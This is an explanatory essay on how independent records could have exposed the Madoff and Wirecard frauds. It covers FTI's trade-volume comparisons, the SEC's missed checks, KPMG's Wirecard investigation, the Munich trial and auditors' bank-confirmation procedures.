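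FTI started with statements that the SEC's New York staff had obtained four years earlier, during an examination in 2005. The statements were for two funds run by Kingate, one of several "feeder funds" that collected money from investors and placed it with Madoff. They gave an average price for the day and a settlement date, but not the date or time of the trade. FTI took the trades that settled from 15 to 18 March 2005, which corresponded to trading on 10, 11, 14 and 15 March.

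On 10 March each fund appeared to have bought and sold shares in 44 companies from the S&P 100 and to have closed every position by the end of the day. FTI chose 14 of these companies: all six listed on Nasdaq (Microsoft, Intel, Dell, Oracle, Amgen and Cisco) and eight picked at random from the 38 listed on the New York Stock Exchange. It included all the Nasdaq companies because only their shares were in OATS, which it could use as a second check on the ACT figures.

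For each company and each day, FTI added up the shares that the two funds appeared to have bought and sold. It then added up the shares that Madoff's whole firm had reported trading. Fourteen companies over four days make 56 comparisons, and in every one the two funds had supposedly traded more than the firm. The smallest gap was a factor of about two. In Oracle on 14 March it was:

1,643,600 ÷ 136,850 ≈ 12

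The first figure comes from the Kingate statements, and the second, which is approximate, comes from ACT. The funds' trading was also well above what the firm had settled according to the clearing corporation's data.

The gap is more telling than the ratio suggests, because the ACT figure should have been the larger of the two. It included shares that Madoff's brokerage bought and sold for other brokers. FTI had also counted the funds of only one client, while Madoff eventually told the SEC that he had "closer to 15" of this kind. The figure for a small part of the firm's business therefore exceeded the figure for the whole firm. FTI's choice of companies matters little, since an unlucky sample could hardly have failed the comparison 56 times out of 56.

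The ACT data were incomplete, and FTI looked at whether the claimed trades could be among those missing. ACT missed, for instance, some of the trades that Madoff's firm made on electronic trading networks and certain sales on the New York exchange. If the brokerage bought 1,000 shares from one customer and sold 700 to another, it might sell the remaining 300 through a member of that exchange, and ACT would not record that sale. But these leftover amounts were small and came from the brokerage's own trading rather than the funds'. The clearing corporation's records would also have included them.

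Someone might still have attributed a twofold difference to how each system counted trades. FTI's other comparison, of shares held rather than shares traded, was harder to dispute. The Kingate funds seemed to hold no shares overnight, so FTI used Fairfield Sentry, another feeder fund, whose confirmations from Madoff included its holdings on 31 January 2005. FTI reversed the trades of the preceding days to work out what the fund should have held on 26 January, and compared this with DTC's figure for the same day.

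| Shares in the 14 companies, 26 January 2005 | Number |
|---|---|
| Held for Fairfield, according to Madoff's papers | 35,682,300 |
| Held by Madoff's entire firm at DTC | 90,200 |

Even if all 90,200 shares in the DTC account had belonged to Fairfield, the fund would have had about a quarter of 1% of the shares its papers showed. FTI thought most of the 90,200 belonged to the brokerage. Madoff acted as custodian for his clients, so his firm, rather than an independent bank, was supposed to hold their shares. If he had bought those shares in the American market, they should have been in the DTC account.

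### Could the trades have been somewhere else?

Madoff told the examiners in 2005 that he traded for institutional clients in Europe before the American markets opened at 9:30 a.m., which would have explained why people could not find his trades in New York. FTI's data did not cover European markets, so the comparison alone could not rule out this explanation.

The story was unlikely, though. London opened at 4:00 a.m. New York time and brokers could report trades to ACT from 8:00 a.m., so trading in London gave Madoff only four extra hours, when few people in Europe were dealing in American shares. He would have had to find buyers and sellers for several hundred thousand shares in each company every day, in a market that professionals considered too thin for large trades. An examiner who knew this would have had a strong reason to ask the European regulators and custodians for their records.

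FTI called the discrepancy a significant red flag that, if followed up, would "likely" have led to the discovery of the Ponzi scheme, or at least of the fictitious trades. That caution seems about right, because the missing trades show that the statements were false but not where the clients' money had gone. Establishing that took later work on the firm's bank account.

Other parts of the portfolio, such as Treasury bills, were harder to check than the shares. Brokers could keep Treasury bills with American or foreign institutions, so no single institution could provide a total, and a foreign one might not have answered the SEC. On some days Fairfield's papers showed only Treasury bills. The bills on Madoff's statements were as fictitious as the shares, but a comparison limited to those days might well have been inconclusive.

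FTI could not test the options either, because its data were incomplete. Madoff told the 2005 examiners that he had stopped using options in his strategy after January 2004, but confirmations his firm issued to Fairfield showed index options in 2005. The examiners could have asked the Options Clearing Corporation, which settles all trades in exchange-listed options. Madoff might have replied that he was trading privately made options, but that would have contradicted his earlier statements that he used only listed options.

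Madoff's clients could not have run FTI's test. The SEC, NASD, Nasdaq, and the parent company of the clearing corporation and the depository had access to the data, but feeder funds and their advisers and auditors could not get it without special legal authority. A client with an independent custodian can compare the custodian's statement with the manager's. Madoff's clients got the reports of both trades and holdings from him, so an auditor who checked one against the other was comparing two records from the same source.

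A client could at least study the prices Madoff reported. In 2004 the SEC came across internal emails from an investment firm that had done this with its own Madoff account. The firm's staff thought it highly unlikely that he could have obtained such prices legitimately. Somebody picking prices afterwards could be expected to produce prices like these, but the firm could not check whether the trades had taken place.

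### The checks that the SEC began

The SEC could look them up, and several times its staff came close to doing so.

In 1992 the SEC suspected that Avellino & Bienes, a firm that invested all its customers' money through Madoff, was running a Ponzi scheme. Examiners visited Madoff and, according to an interview transcript published by the SEC, planned to compare the shares he supposedly held for this client at the end of October with his firm's account at the Depository Trust Company (DTC). FTI ran nearly the same test seventeen years later, but the 1992 examiners got DTC's records from Madoff, so they had only evidence that he supplied. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's Inspector General told the Senate that the examiners would have had an "excellent chance" of uncovering the fraud that year if they had gone to DTC itself.

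Examiners in Washington made the next attempt after a hedge fund manager complained about Madoff in 2003. They drafted a letter, dated 17 December 2003, asking NASD for his trading data, but never sent it. They later explained that the data would have taken too long to review. This concern had some basis, since the raw ACT files contained duplicate records and FTI itself recommended that NASD's successor build a cleaner version. But FTI needed data for only 14 companies and four days. The Washington team later moved to an inquiry into mutual funds, and nobody finished the examination.

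The New York office had opened its own examination without knowing about the one in Washington. Its staff had questions about how Madoff carried out and settled his clients' trades. He told them that Barclays Bank cleared trades for the brokers he used in London, and in early May 2005 the office wrote to Barclays. It asked for records of all trading for Fairfield Sentry and Kingate, and in any account over which Madoff had authority.

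Barclays replied within about two weeks. It said that Madoff's firm had recently opened an account, but that the account had no recent transactions. It added that a Madoff company also had a trading relationship with Barclays Capital Securities, a British affiliate.

This did not prove fraud, because an examiner could reasonably have supposed that the trades had gone through the affiliate. The obvious next step was to write to the affiliate, but nobody did. The assistant director who received the reply saw no need for further action, and his examiners testified that he had not shared the reply with them. Later that month a supervisor told them to confirm how Madoff carried out and cleared his trades. They asked Madoff himself and accepted his answers, although one examiner found him "somewhat vague".

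Some examiners also believed they might face legal liability if they contacted the feeder funds. The funds could have exposed some of Madoff's lies by telling the examiners how many accounts they had with him and who decided on the trades, but they did not know whether the trades were real.

In 2006, after Markopolos's 2005 letter, lawyers in the SEC's enforcement division made two more attempts to check Madoff's trades against outside records. They asked NASD whether Madoff had held any options on a particular date, learned that he had not, and did not follow up. They also drafted a letter to obtain documents from the European firms that Madoff said he traded with, but decided not to send it.

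Madoff gave the lawyers another chance to check his claims when he testified under oath in May 2006. He said that the trades for all his investment clients cleared through his account at DTC, where he kept the clients' shares separate from the firm's own, and he gave the lawyers the account number. This undermined the European explanation, because shares held at DTC could be counted there whether he had bought them in London or New York. The lawyers needed only to ask the depository how many there were.

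Madoff later told the Inspector General's staff that he had expected to be caught the following Monday. "I thought it was the end game, over," he said, as quoted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*. He said he was "astonished" when nobody followed up. The evidence that the SEC failed to call does not depend on his memory, though a convicted fraudster's account of his own feelings may be unreliable. According to the Inspector General's report, quoted by Benefits Canada, SEC staff would have "immediately realized" that he was trading nowhere near the volume he claimed if they had called.

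The principle was known within the SEC. A senior examiner told the Inspector General that a person running a Ponzi scheme would not hesitate to make up records, so independent verification, for instance through DTC, was essential (Insurance Journal, 2009). But the agency had no rule requiring its staff to verify records independently. Report 468 proposed that examiners must check a sample of trades or balances with independent third parties whenever an examination involves specific allegations of fraud. It also recommended giving examiners direct access to the depository, clearing and trading databases, so that they would no longer have to request data by letter and wait for a reply. The SEC's examinations office agreed to both proposals.

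## What Wirecard's papers could and could not prove

Most of the papers Madoff showed examiners came from his own firm. Wirecard's papers on third-party acquiring looked like better evidence because many carried other companies' names. Partner firms stated how many card payments they had processed for Wirecard's merchants, and a trustee stated how much of Wirecard's money it held.

Between October 2019 and April 2020, KPMG tried to establish what these papers proved. It finished its report two months before Wirecard collapsed, so it wrote without hindsight. The report lists what KPMG asked for and never received.

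### Card acquiring and the partner business

When a shopper pays an online shop €100 by card, an acquirer (a bank or payment company) collects the money from the shopper's bank through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, and pays it to the shop minus a fee. If the goods never arrive and the shopper disputes the payment, the acquirer may have to return the €100 (a chargeback) and recover it from the shop. If the shop has gone bankrupt by then, the acquirer loses the money.

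Wirecard did this work itself for many merchants, but in third-party acquiring its partners supposedly did it. The three main partners were Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines, according to finanzen.at's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026). Under the arrangement KPMG examined, Wirecard counted the merchants' whole fee as revenue and the partner's commission as a cost, and the partner owed Wirecard the rest.

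Suppose the fee on a €100 payment is €5 and the partner's commission is €1. Wirecard would make these entries:

| Event | Document behind it | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner reports the payment | Partner's statement | Receivables €4, cost of materials €1 | Revenue €5 |
| The partner pays Wirecard's share | Trustee's balance confirmation | Cash in trust account €4 | Receivables €4 |

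The entries balance, as the joinery's did. But the joinery made the chairs itself, dealt with the café and saw the €1,800 arrive in its bank account. Wirecard did not process these payments and had no contract with the merchants, and most of the money never reached its accounts. Its bookkeepers relied on statements that the partners emailed each quarter, and made their entries from spreadsheets that two of the partners also sent.

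The money supposedly went to a trustee as security for Wirecard's promise to cover the partners' losses, including those from chargebacks and card network fines. This was plausible, since card payments do carry such risks. But it meant that large sums could build up in Asia without anyone expecting Wirecard to spend them. KPMG noticed that the balances grew roughly in step with partner revenue.

Wirecard reported the trust money as cash and told the *Financial Times* that it could withdraw the funds at any time. KPMG had doubts, because Wirecard would have had to provide other security if it withdrew too much, and there were signs that it didn't have enough. In 2016 it would also have needed the partner's consent. KPMG thought that the money might belong under another heading in the balance sheet, though it accepted that the accounting rules left room for judgement. The choice of heading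 mattered only if the money existed.

### The file that KPMG received

Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG on 31 October 2019, about two weeks after the *Financial Times* published internal spreadsheets on the partner business. The investigators worked at Wirecard's offices, inspected documents at EY and interviewed business partners in Dubai and the Philippines. Wirecard repeatedly postponed interviews with its own staff and took months to supply some documents. For the years 2016 to 2018, the file looked like this:

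| Step in the business | What KPMG received | What it did not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers pay merchants | Screenshots of total payment volumes | Records of individual payments |
| Partners serve merchants | Account names used in the statements | The merchants' contracts, and a key to the account names |
| Partners settle with Wirecard | Contracts, price schedules, quarterly statements, confirmed balances and minutes of meetings | Originals of most documents, and signatures on some copies |
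| Partners pay into the trust accounts | The trustee's confirmations of the balances | Statements or confirmations from the bank |

Almost all the papers concerned the relationship between Wirecard and its partners. In March 2020, representatives of two partners also described that relationship to KPMG's investigators, and their description matched what the investigators had already heard. It would have matched whether the business was real or everyone had agreed on the same story.

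Wirecard could therefore produce a partner's statement to support its revenue and a trustee's letter to support its cash. Someone who checked each ledger entry for a supporting document might well have called the file complete. But KPMG could test neither completeness nor existence for these years. To test completeness, it would have had to trace the card payments forward into the ledger, and it had no records of those payments.

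Wirecard also lacked some records that a company of its size should have had. According to Wirecard, nobody took minutes at meetings of its management board. Some settlements with partners departed from the contracts, and the explanation was that the two sides had agreed to the changes through their conduct, not in writing. The management board's resolution appointing a new trustee was dated 20 February 2020, about three months after that trustee had taken over. KPMG found no evidence that anyone at Wirecard had checked whether either trustee was reliable.

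Other papers arrived too late for anyone to examine them. Wirecard had told KPMG that no formal minutes existed for its partner meetings in 2016 and 2017. On 23 April 2020, the day before KPMG stopped accepting documents, EY gave it minutes for both years. A set of price agreements had arrived the day before. KPMG did not test the authenticity of anything it received on or after 17 April. The delay alone does not show that the papers were forged, because a disorganised company can also find genuine papers at the last minute.

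Braun's written response to the charges, *Stellungnahme zur Anklage*, quotes supervisory board minutes from that month. They record that Braun, the chief executive, told the board that three or four more days could be decisive and lead to fundamental improvements in KPMG's report. The board postponed publication to 27 April so that KPMG could take the new documents into account. Braun's wish for more time does not show whether he believed in the papers, because he would also have wanted the delay if he knew they were false and hoped KPMG would accept them.

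### Sums that came out right

KPMG recalculated the partners' revenue for 2016 to 2018 by applying the agreed commission rates to the volumes in the partners' statements.

| Share of partner revenue | What KPMG could do |
|---|---|
| About 40% | Check it almost fully against the contracts |
| About 35% | Check it in part, because some rates could not be matched to account names |
| About 12% | Estimate it from an average commission rate |
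| About 13% | Nothing |

KPMG could recalculate about 75% of the revenue at least in part. For the 12% that it estimated, its figure was within about 6% of what Wirecard had booked. Where it could compare the settlements with the contracts, it found errors of €5 million in revenue and €9 million in costs, which together had made Wirecard's income €14 million lower than the contracts allowed. A reader looking for inflated profits might have found that reassuring, because a company that was inventing profits would be unlikely to understate them.

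Recalculating Wirecard's commission shows only that the arithmetic is correct. If a partner's statement lists €100 million of payments and the contract gives Wirecard 4%, the correct commission is €4 million, even if no shopper bought anything.

Wirecard's own controls had the same weakness. At quarterly meetings, its staff compared the partners' statements with figures on the partners' screens and reportedly tolerated differences of up to 5%. They also compared the statements with Wirecard's sales forecasts. KPMG saw no sign that the staff had examined individual payments, and they had not checked the commission rates against the contracts.

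The ledger agreed with the trust accounts because Wirecard adjusted it each quarter to match the balance the trustee confirmed. The trustee did not list the payments that made up the balance, and Wirecard recorded the change as a single entry. If the confirmed balance rose from €300 million to €340 million, for example, Wirecard would record €40 million as paid. KPMG found no discrepancies between the ledger and the trustee's confirmations, but this method made discrepancies very unlikely.

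Bank records should have broken the circle. According to Wirecard's ledger, the partners paid about €1 billion into the trust accounts in these three years, and KPMG had no bank statement for any of it. It did have statements for €85 million that two partners had paid into Wirecard companies' accounts at Wirecard Bank:

€85 million ÷ (€1,000 million + €85 million) ≈ 8%

Wirecard owned Wirecard Bank, so even the bank's statements were internal evidence. They could show that a partner had sent money, but not that the partner had earned it from merchants' card payments.

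KPMG asked for statements or confirmations from the bank that was supposed to hold the trust accounts and called them "absolutely necessary". It heard that the trustee had ended the relationship in late 2019 and no longer answered enquiries. A new trustee had supposedly moved the balances to two other banks. Copies of statements for four new accounts showed a first deposit of €1,000 in each, followed by one transfer on 16 December 2019. The statements did not mention Wirecard, and KPMG could not connect the money to anything the partners had earned. So even if the balances were real, they did not prove the revenue, and KPMG had not yet heard directly from the banks whether they were real.

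### Calling the customers

*Financial Times* reporters tried to contact the Dubai partner's 34 listed clients. They found that eight had shut down before their names appeared beside monthly payment figures for 2017, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner. These results, which KPMG quotes, left at least 23 of the 34 names in doubt.

A shop may take card payments through an intermediary and never learn which acquirer is behind it, and some of the merchants reportedly had such an arrangement. A "no" over the telephone from one of the 15 was therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. It is harder to explain how a company that had shut down could be taking card payments.

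Wirecard replied that the names were labels for "customer clusters", each containing hundreds of real merchants, rather than individual customers. It told KPMG that it had kept some labels after the original customer left because changing them would have been too much work. Whistleblowers who knew Wirecard's business in several countries told the *Financial Times* that they had never seen this practice.

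KPMG investigated the eight companies that had reportedly closed and concluded that seven might have been closed or inactive in 2017, while another company had taken over the eighth only at the end of that year. This was consistent with the newspaper's findings but did not settle the dispute, because old labels would also have included closed companies.

If a name in the ledger need not refer to the company with that name, a denial from that company cannot show that the sale was false. Wirecard could have identified the real customers. KPMG asked for lists matching the names to actual companies for 2016 to 2018 but never received them, so it could not verify that these customer relationships existed.

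Wirecard provided customer lists for 2019 that named 33 companies. KPMG found 32 of them in their countries' company registers. At the address given for the other, it found a company with nearly the same name. This check could show that a company existed, but not whether it had used the partner or how much money it had taken by card. Someone inventing a customer list could copy real names from a register.

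### The payments of December 2019

Wirecard had not supplied data on partner payments, saying that the partners held them. That reason no longer applied after Wirecard moved the processing of these payments to its own platform in 2019. On 15 April 2020, KPMG received more than 200 million records of approved payments for December 2019, spread over 863 merchant accounts, an average of more than 230,000 payments per account.

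The investigators added up the payments and compared the totals with the partners' statements. The differences ranged from zero to 0.017%. They also checked how often different amounts occurred, the highest and average payments for each account, and which fields were blank. Wirecard could answer their questions about the results. KPMG reported that it had so far found nothing to raise significant doubts about the authenticity of the data.

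This was the most detailed evidence Wirecard produced, and its volume must have made it seem hard to fake. But Wirecard supplied the data, the partners supplied the statements, and Wirecard had made its ledger entries from those statements. A person who controlled the data could choose a total and then generate payments that added up to it, much as Madoff's staff chose a profit and then found trades to match. Tests of how the amounts are distributed may expose a careless forger, but a careful one can copy the pattern from genuine payments, and Wirecard processed many of those in its ordinary business.

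KPMG still planned to compare the December payments with money arriving in the trust accounts, and to ask merchants to confirm a sample, part of it random. The merchants' answers would have provided evidence from outside Wirecard, its partners and the trustee. KPMG had done neither check when it published its report, and it warned that the results might change. It also refused to draw conclusions from one month about the rest of 2019 or the three years before.

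Since then, the evidence that the whole partner business was fake has become much stronger. The insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, has found no trace of the missing money, according to finanzen.at. In September 2026, the presiding judge said the court had found no indication of a real partner business. He was speaking about the business in general, but his remark also bears on the December data. If the verdict follows that view, the records cannot have described real partner payments. They could still have been invented or copied from payments that Wirecard had processed elsewhere.

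### Two accounts of one investigation

KPMG could not determine whether the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed and was correct. It called this an "obstacle to the investigation" and blamed mainly the partners' unwillingness to cooperate, but also poor internal organisation.

On the morning of 28 April 2020, shortly after receiving the report, Wirecard issued a stock exchange notice, *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020). It announced that KPMG had identified no incriminating evidence for the allegations of balance sheet forgery, and that nothing in the report required a change to the accounts for 2016 to 2018. Five days later, in Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), the company went further:

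| Subject | KPMG's finding | Wirecard's version |
|---|---|---|
| Partner revenue, 2016 to 2018 | Could neither confirm nor rule it out | Amount and existence confirmed to the standard of an annual audit |
| Customers | 32 of 33 companies on a 2019 list appeared in registers | Existence of 97% of client relationships verified "beyond doubt" |
| December 2019 data | No significant doubts so far, with checks unfinished | No reason to doubt the data |

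The 97% is 32 divided by 33. KPMG had shown that 32 companies were registered, and Wirecard presented this as proof that they were its customers.

Wirecard argued that an annual audit and a forensic investigation require different evidence, and that its papers on revenue had been good enough for an audit. The requirements do differ, and KPMG said it had applied higher standards in some respects, such as tracing chains of transactions to their origin. But KPMG had not audited the accounts and expressly gave no audit opinion on them. The confirmation Wirecard cited could only have come from EY's earlier audits, and the dispute was partly about whether those audits had relied on good evidence.

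KPMG's mandate was to report what it could establish, and it could establish neither that the revenue was real nor that it was false. The two possibilities were still not equally likely. If the business was real, somebody should have been able to produce a bank statement for at least part of the €1 billion, or name a merchant who would confirm its payments. The partners and the trustee might have had honest reasons for refusing to help. But Wirecard had every reason to find such evidence, and its failure to do so in almost six months made the business harder to believe in.

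### Documents made for the investigation

At least some of the papers KPMG received were forged, according to a news report, *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents for KPMG special audit* (2022). The forgeries concerned a €50 million payment that Wirecard had received in 2018, purportedly from one of the trust accounts in Asia. The trustee had supposedly sent the money at the request of Wirecard's chief accountant, and KPMG wanted to see the accountant's authorisation.

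The police found evidence that the chief accountant had forged documents about the payment in early 2020. KPMG and EY both received them. The accountant admitted the forgery but denied any part in the wider fraud and blamed Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, who disappeared in 2020. The forged documents explained a real payment. A bank could have confirmed that Wirecard had received €50 million, but this would not have shown that the trustee had sent the money from a large fund of partner profits.

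In its report, KPMG had allowed for the possibility of forgery. It had received almost everything as copies and stated that it could not verify whether they were authentic.

### The Munich trial

The trial of Braun, Oliver Bellenhaus and the former chief accountant opened on 8 December 2022. Bellenhaus had worked for Wirecard in Dubai. The charges include misstating the accounts from 2015, market manipulation, breach of trust and organised fraud, according to DAS INVESTMENT's *Wirecard-Gerichtsverfahren hat begonnen*. Prosecutors say the defendants invented the partner revenue, and that Wirecard would have reported losses without it. The court first planned 100 days of hearings. By December 2026 it had held more than 300, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) reports.

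Everyone in court accepts that people at Wirecard committed fraud involving billions. The judges have shown the defendants sham contracts and forged account balances. The dispute is over what the fraud consisted of and who took part. Bellenhaus, the prosecution's main witness, calls the figures in the accounts "synthetic fictions". Braun says the partner business was real and that Marsalek, Bellenhaus and others stole its profits without his knowledge.

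In his written response, *Stellungnahme zur Anklage*, Braun argues that partner revenue flowed into the partners' accounts at Wirecard Bank and that the thieves stole it from those accounts. As evidence, he cites Bellenhaus's quarterly reports, which he considers too detailed to have been made without real payment data. He says these data were stored on an outside platform and that Bellenhaus destroyed them to hide the theft.

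The missing records do little to decide between the two versions. In both, the trustee's papers could be false and the money missing, and a culprit might want to destroy the data. Evidence from merchants and banks could help more. If Braun is right, thousands or millions of shoppers paid real shops, and those shops, their banks and the card networks should have records of the payments.

In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said that extensive investigations had produced nothing to support Braun's version. Rhein-Zeitung reports that the judges called that version "speculation" and that Födisch saw no evidence of the alleged theft either. The search had gaps, because dozens of witnesses abroad could not be traced, refused to testify or did not reply. But missing witnesses can hardly explain why a business that supposedly handled more than 200 million payments in one month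 has left no convincing trace. These remarks are the judges' assessment of the evidence so far, given to inform the defendants, and are not a verdict.

No document has emerged that proves beyond doubt that Braun was involved in the fraud, though the chat histories on his phone were gone when he gave it to prosecutors in the summer of 2020. He points out that he had put most of his fortune into Wirecard shares. Early in the trial, his lawyer Alfred Dierlamm also argued that a gang leader would not have called in KPMG on his own initiative, as *Wirecard boss's lawyer calls allegations absurd in fraud trial* reports. Both facts fit a man who believed in the business, but they could also fit one who needed the share price to hold and expected the papers to satisfy the investigators. Neither fact helps much in deciding whether the payments took place.

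On 30 September 2026, Braun's defence tried to have the trial suspended, which would have meant starting it again. According to finanzen.at's *Wirecard* (2026), it wanted to wait for the outcome of a separate case in Koblenz against a former Wirecard sales manager for Asia, who had worked closely with Marsalek. For years German prosecutors could not reach her in Singapore, where she lived, but she was extradited early in 2026 and charged in July. LKZ's *Wirecard* (2026) reports that the court refused the defence's request in October. In November a verdict before Christmas still seemed possible, but by early December the court planned to give it on 14 January 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung. If the court convicts Braun, it may also confiscate almost €39 million that it would treat as his reward for the crime.

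## Confirming a bank balance with the bank itself

The auditor can write to the bank to find out whether the second café's €1,800 ever reached the joinery's account. This is usually simple, but it involves several steps, and someone who wants to deceive the auditor can interfere at each of them.

### Six steps and how a fraudster can interfere

PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), the current American standard on confirmations, covers most of the procedure.

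The auditor first chooses which accounts to ask about. The owner can influence this choice by handing over a list that includes the account with money in it but leaves out the one with a large overdraft. The auditor should therefore consider asking each bank about loans, credit lines and guarantees as well as the balance.

The auditor then has to make sure that the request is properly addressed, because the owner may supply an email address for "our contact at the bank" that really belongs to his cousin. It is safest to look up the bank's details in a source that the owner doesn't control.

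The auditor then sends the request himself. If the letter gives the balance as €1,800 and asks the bank to agree, a hurried clerk may tick the box without checking. A blank form makes the clerk look up the figure, which can give better evidence, though fewer recipients may reply. A negative request asks for an answer only if the figure is wrong, so a letter that nobody opened looks the same as agreement. The PCAOB does not accept negative requests as sufficient on their own. The owner can interfere by offering to send the letter with the joinery's post, or by influencing an online service that carries it. The auditor must not use such a service if the company can override its controls.

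The bank must also send its reply directly to the auditor. If the reply goes to the joinery, the owner can open the envelope and replace the letter. The auditor should then ask the bank to resend it directly, and treat the request as unanswered if nothing arrives. A reply given only by telephone also counts as no answer.

When a reply arrives, the auditor checks who sent it. Warning signs include a reply that comes from a different address than the one on the request, has no signature, or neither includes nor mentions the original letter. The auditor should also consider whether the person replying has a reason to lie. An accomplice inside the real bank is the hardest to detect, because they can reply on the bank's own letterhead.

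If the bank doesn't reply, the auditor should follow up and then look for other evidence, for instance by viewing the account on the bank's secure website. A dishonest owner can take advantage of the missing reply by offering a plausible explanation and a photocopy when the deadline is close and everyone wants to finish.

### PayEasy's address

EY met several of these problems when it audited Wirecard's 2014 accounts, before the trust accounts existed. The accounting firm Rödl & Partner describes them in *Wirecard-Untersuchungsausschuss* (2021), its report for the German parliamentary committee that investigated the collapse. The firm's team, led by Martin Wambach, spent a month examining EY's working papers.

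EY asked a selection of ordinary customers to confirm debts to Wirecard totaling €11.3 million. It received confirmations for only 10% of that amount and accepted internal memos from Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, for the rest. Three partner firms in the third-party acquiring business supposedly owed about €128 million together, and all three confirmed their balances exactly.

The auditors asked EY's own forensic specialists to establish that one of these partners, PayEasy in the Philippines, existed. PayEasy accounted for about 13% of the group's revenue that year. In March 2015 a colleague from EY's Philippine firm went to the address Wirecard had supplied, in an office tower in Makati, near Manila, and learned that PayEasy had moved out. The building's managers did not know when it had left or where it had gone. PayEasy's website did not work, and its telephone line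 was always busy. The Philippine companies regulator still had it on the register, but held no document more recent than 2011 and could not say whether it was active.

The colleague reported the last of these findings at 7:26 on the morning of 13 March. At 9:27, according to the emails in EY's files, PayEasy's financial controller wrote to Marsalek with the explanation that a regional office had failed to pass on old paper records. Marsalek forwarded the email at 9:30 to the chief financial officer, Burkhard Ley, who sent it to EY's auditor at 9:58.

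Rödl & Partner found no sign that anyone at EY checked the explanation. The email had passed through two members of Wirecard's management board, so it was internal evidence regardless of who wrote it. The auditors had also noticed that a €23 million payment credited to PayEasy came from another company. They wrote "payer is a third party (unknown)" beside it, in German, but recorded no further work. The memo on the background checks ended with no objections, and EY signed its opinion on 7 April.

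PayEasy may well have existed as a registered company, as EY's later checks indicated. But the specialists had asked whether a business on this scale was operating there, and EY let Wirecard answer that question.

### Letters from the trustee

From 2015 the partners supposedly paid Wirecard's share of the fees into trust accounts. The trustee was Citadelle Corporate Services, a small firm in Singapore. The trust agreement gave Wirecard no right to bank statements, a bank's confirmation of the balance or even proof that anyone had opened the accounts. A company that really had hundreds of millions of euros with a trustee would normally insist on all three.

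EY asked both the partners and Citadelle to confirm the balances. Citadelle's letters for 2015 and 2016 were not addressed to EY, and Rödl & Partner found nothing in the files to show that they had come to it directly. The letters also had other oddities:

- Citadelle's letterhead gave different email addresses, one of them apparently a Yahoo account, and different versions of the contact's name.
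- One letter placed €41.5 million belonging to the Dubai partner, Al Alam, in an account that otherwise belonged to Senjo, the Singapore partner.
- The Wirecard company named as the owner of the money in that account changed during 2016.
- For the end of 2016 the letter on the same account was missing. The most recent one gave a balance of €84 million on 22 November, and the files did not show where the money went when the account stopped serving the partner business.

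Careless office staff at a small trustee might produce letters like these, but the signature on one of them was harder to explain. The man who signed it for Citadelle had the same name and identity number as the company secretary of a Senjo company. He was supposed to be holding money safely between Senjo and Wirecard while also working for Senjo. EY's background check in 2016 had recorded his post there, but the auditors did not follow up the connection.

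Even perfect letters from Citadelle, the trustee, would not have confirmed the balance. Citadelle claimed that a bank kept the money in Citadelle's name, so only the bank could confirm how much was there. Asking the trustee was like asking the joinery's accountant what the joinery has in the bank. He may know and may be honest, but the auditor still has only his word for it.

Alexander Geschonneck, who led the KPMG investigation, told the Bundestag committee that his team's checks on the trust accounts were "not rocket science" and that EY had not made them before, according to the NZ Herald. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* quotes Wambach's later addendum on the 2018 audit, which concluded that EY seemed to have checked the partner revenue only indirectly, through confirmations from the partners and the trustee. The same letters therefore supported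 both the cash and the revenue, and if they were false, they supported neither.

Years before KPMG did, EY doubted whether the trust money should count as cash. In its papers on the 2015 accounts, EY first concluded that it should not. It later reversed this on the grounds that Wirecard could replace the money within three months with a bank guarantee as security for the partners. Rödl & Partner found no evidence in the files that any bank would have given such a guarantee. Counting the money as cash made Wirecard's balance sheet look much more solid, and readers who see "cash" are unlikely to suspect that the evidence for it is a letter from a trustee.

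### Manila and the end of Wirecard

Wirecard said that a lawyer in Manila had replaced Citadelle as trustee in late 2019, and that the money was now held at two of the largest Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI). The change would have helped anyone with something to hide, because the new trustee could plausibly know nothing about the earlier years.

EY did seek evidence from the banks for the 2019 accounts. Auditors travelled to Manila in March 2020 and met the new trustee. EY's files very probably also contained balance confirmations addressed to EY, one from BDO dated 16 March and one from BPI dated 17 March. These appeared to be the evidence that had been missing for years.

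The confirmations were false. The head offices of both banks disowned the documents in June, saying that Wirecard was not their client. BDO blamed an employee who had falsified a certificate, and BPI suspended a junior manager whose signature appeared on one of the documents. The Philippine central bank said that none of the money had entered the country's financial system. The fraudsters apparently had help inside real banks, or at least obtained names and letterheads from them. An auditor who visits a branch with the trustee relies on the trustee's choice of branch and staff, which an enquiry to head office avoids.

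| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June | EY writes to the chairman of Wirecard's supervisory board about possible irregularities |
| 18 June | Wirecard announces that EY cannot confirm €1.9 billion of cash and will not yet sign the 2019 accounts |
| 19 June | Markus Braun resigns as chief executive |
| 22 June | Wirecard says that the money probably does not exist |
| 25 June | Wirecard files for insolvency |

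Wirecard had published audited accounts for years with this money in them. Once the banks had given a direct answer, it lasted nine days.

### Was EY negligent or deceived?

EY says it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, BNN Bloomberg reports. This is a strong defence for March 2020. Somebody went to great trouble to produce false bank confirmations, and EY kept asking until the banks exposed them. The German auditing standard at the time also let auditors treat documents as genuine unless they saw signs that they were not.

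The defence is weaker for the earlier years. The fraudsters had no need to corrupt a bank employee in 2016 if the auditors were going to accept a letter from the trustee. A request to the bank in Singapore might not have ended the fraud, since the reply could also have been forged. But it would have forced the fraudsters to attempt something much harder, with a real chance of failure each year.

EY's auditors also visited the partner companies: Al Alam in 2015, PayEasy in 2016 and Senjo in 2017. They made test purchases on merchants' websites and followed one on a screen in Al Alam's system. Rödl & Partner accepted the purchases as proof that outside customers existed, which seems generous, since Al Alam controlled the screen. Most of the other evidence was also only as trustworthy as the partner companies. The investigators suggested that EY could have tried to bypass these companies, for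 instance by writing to the merchants.

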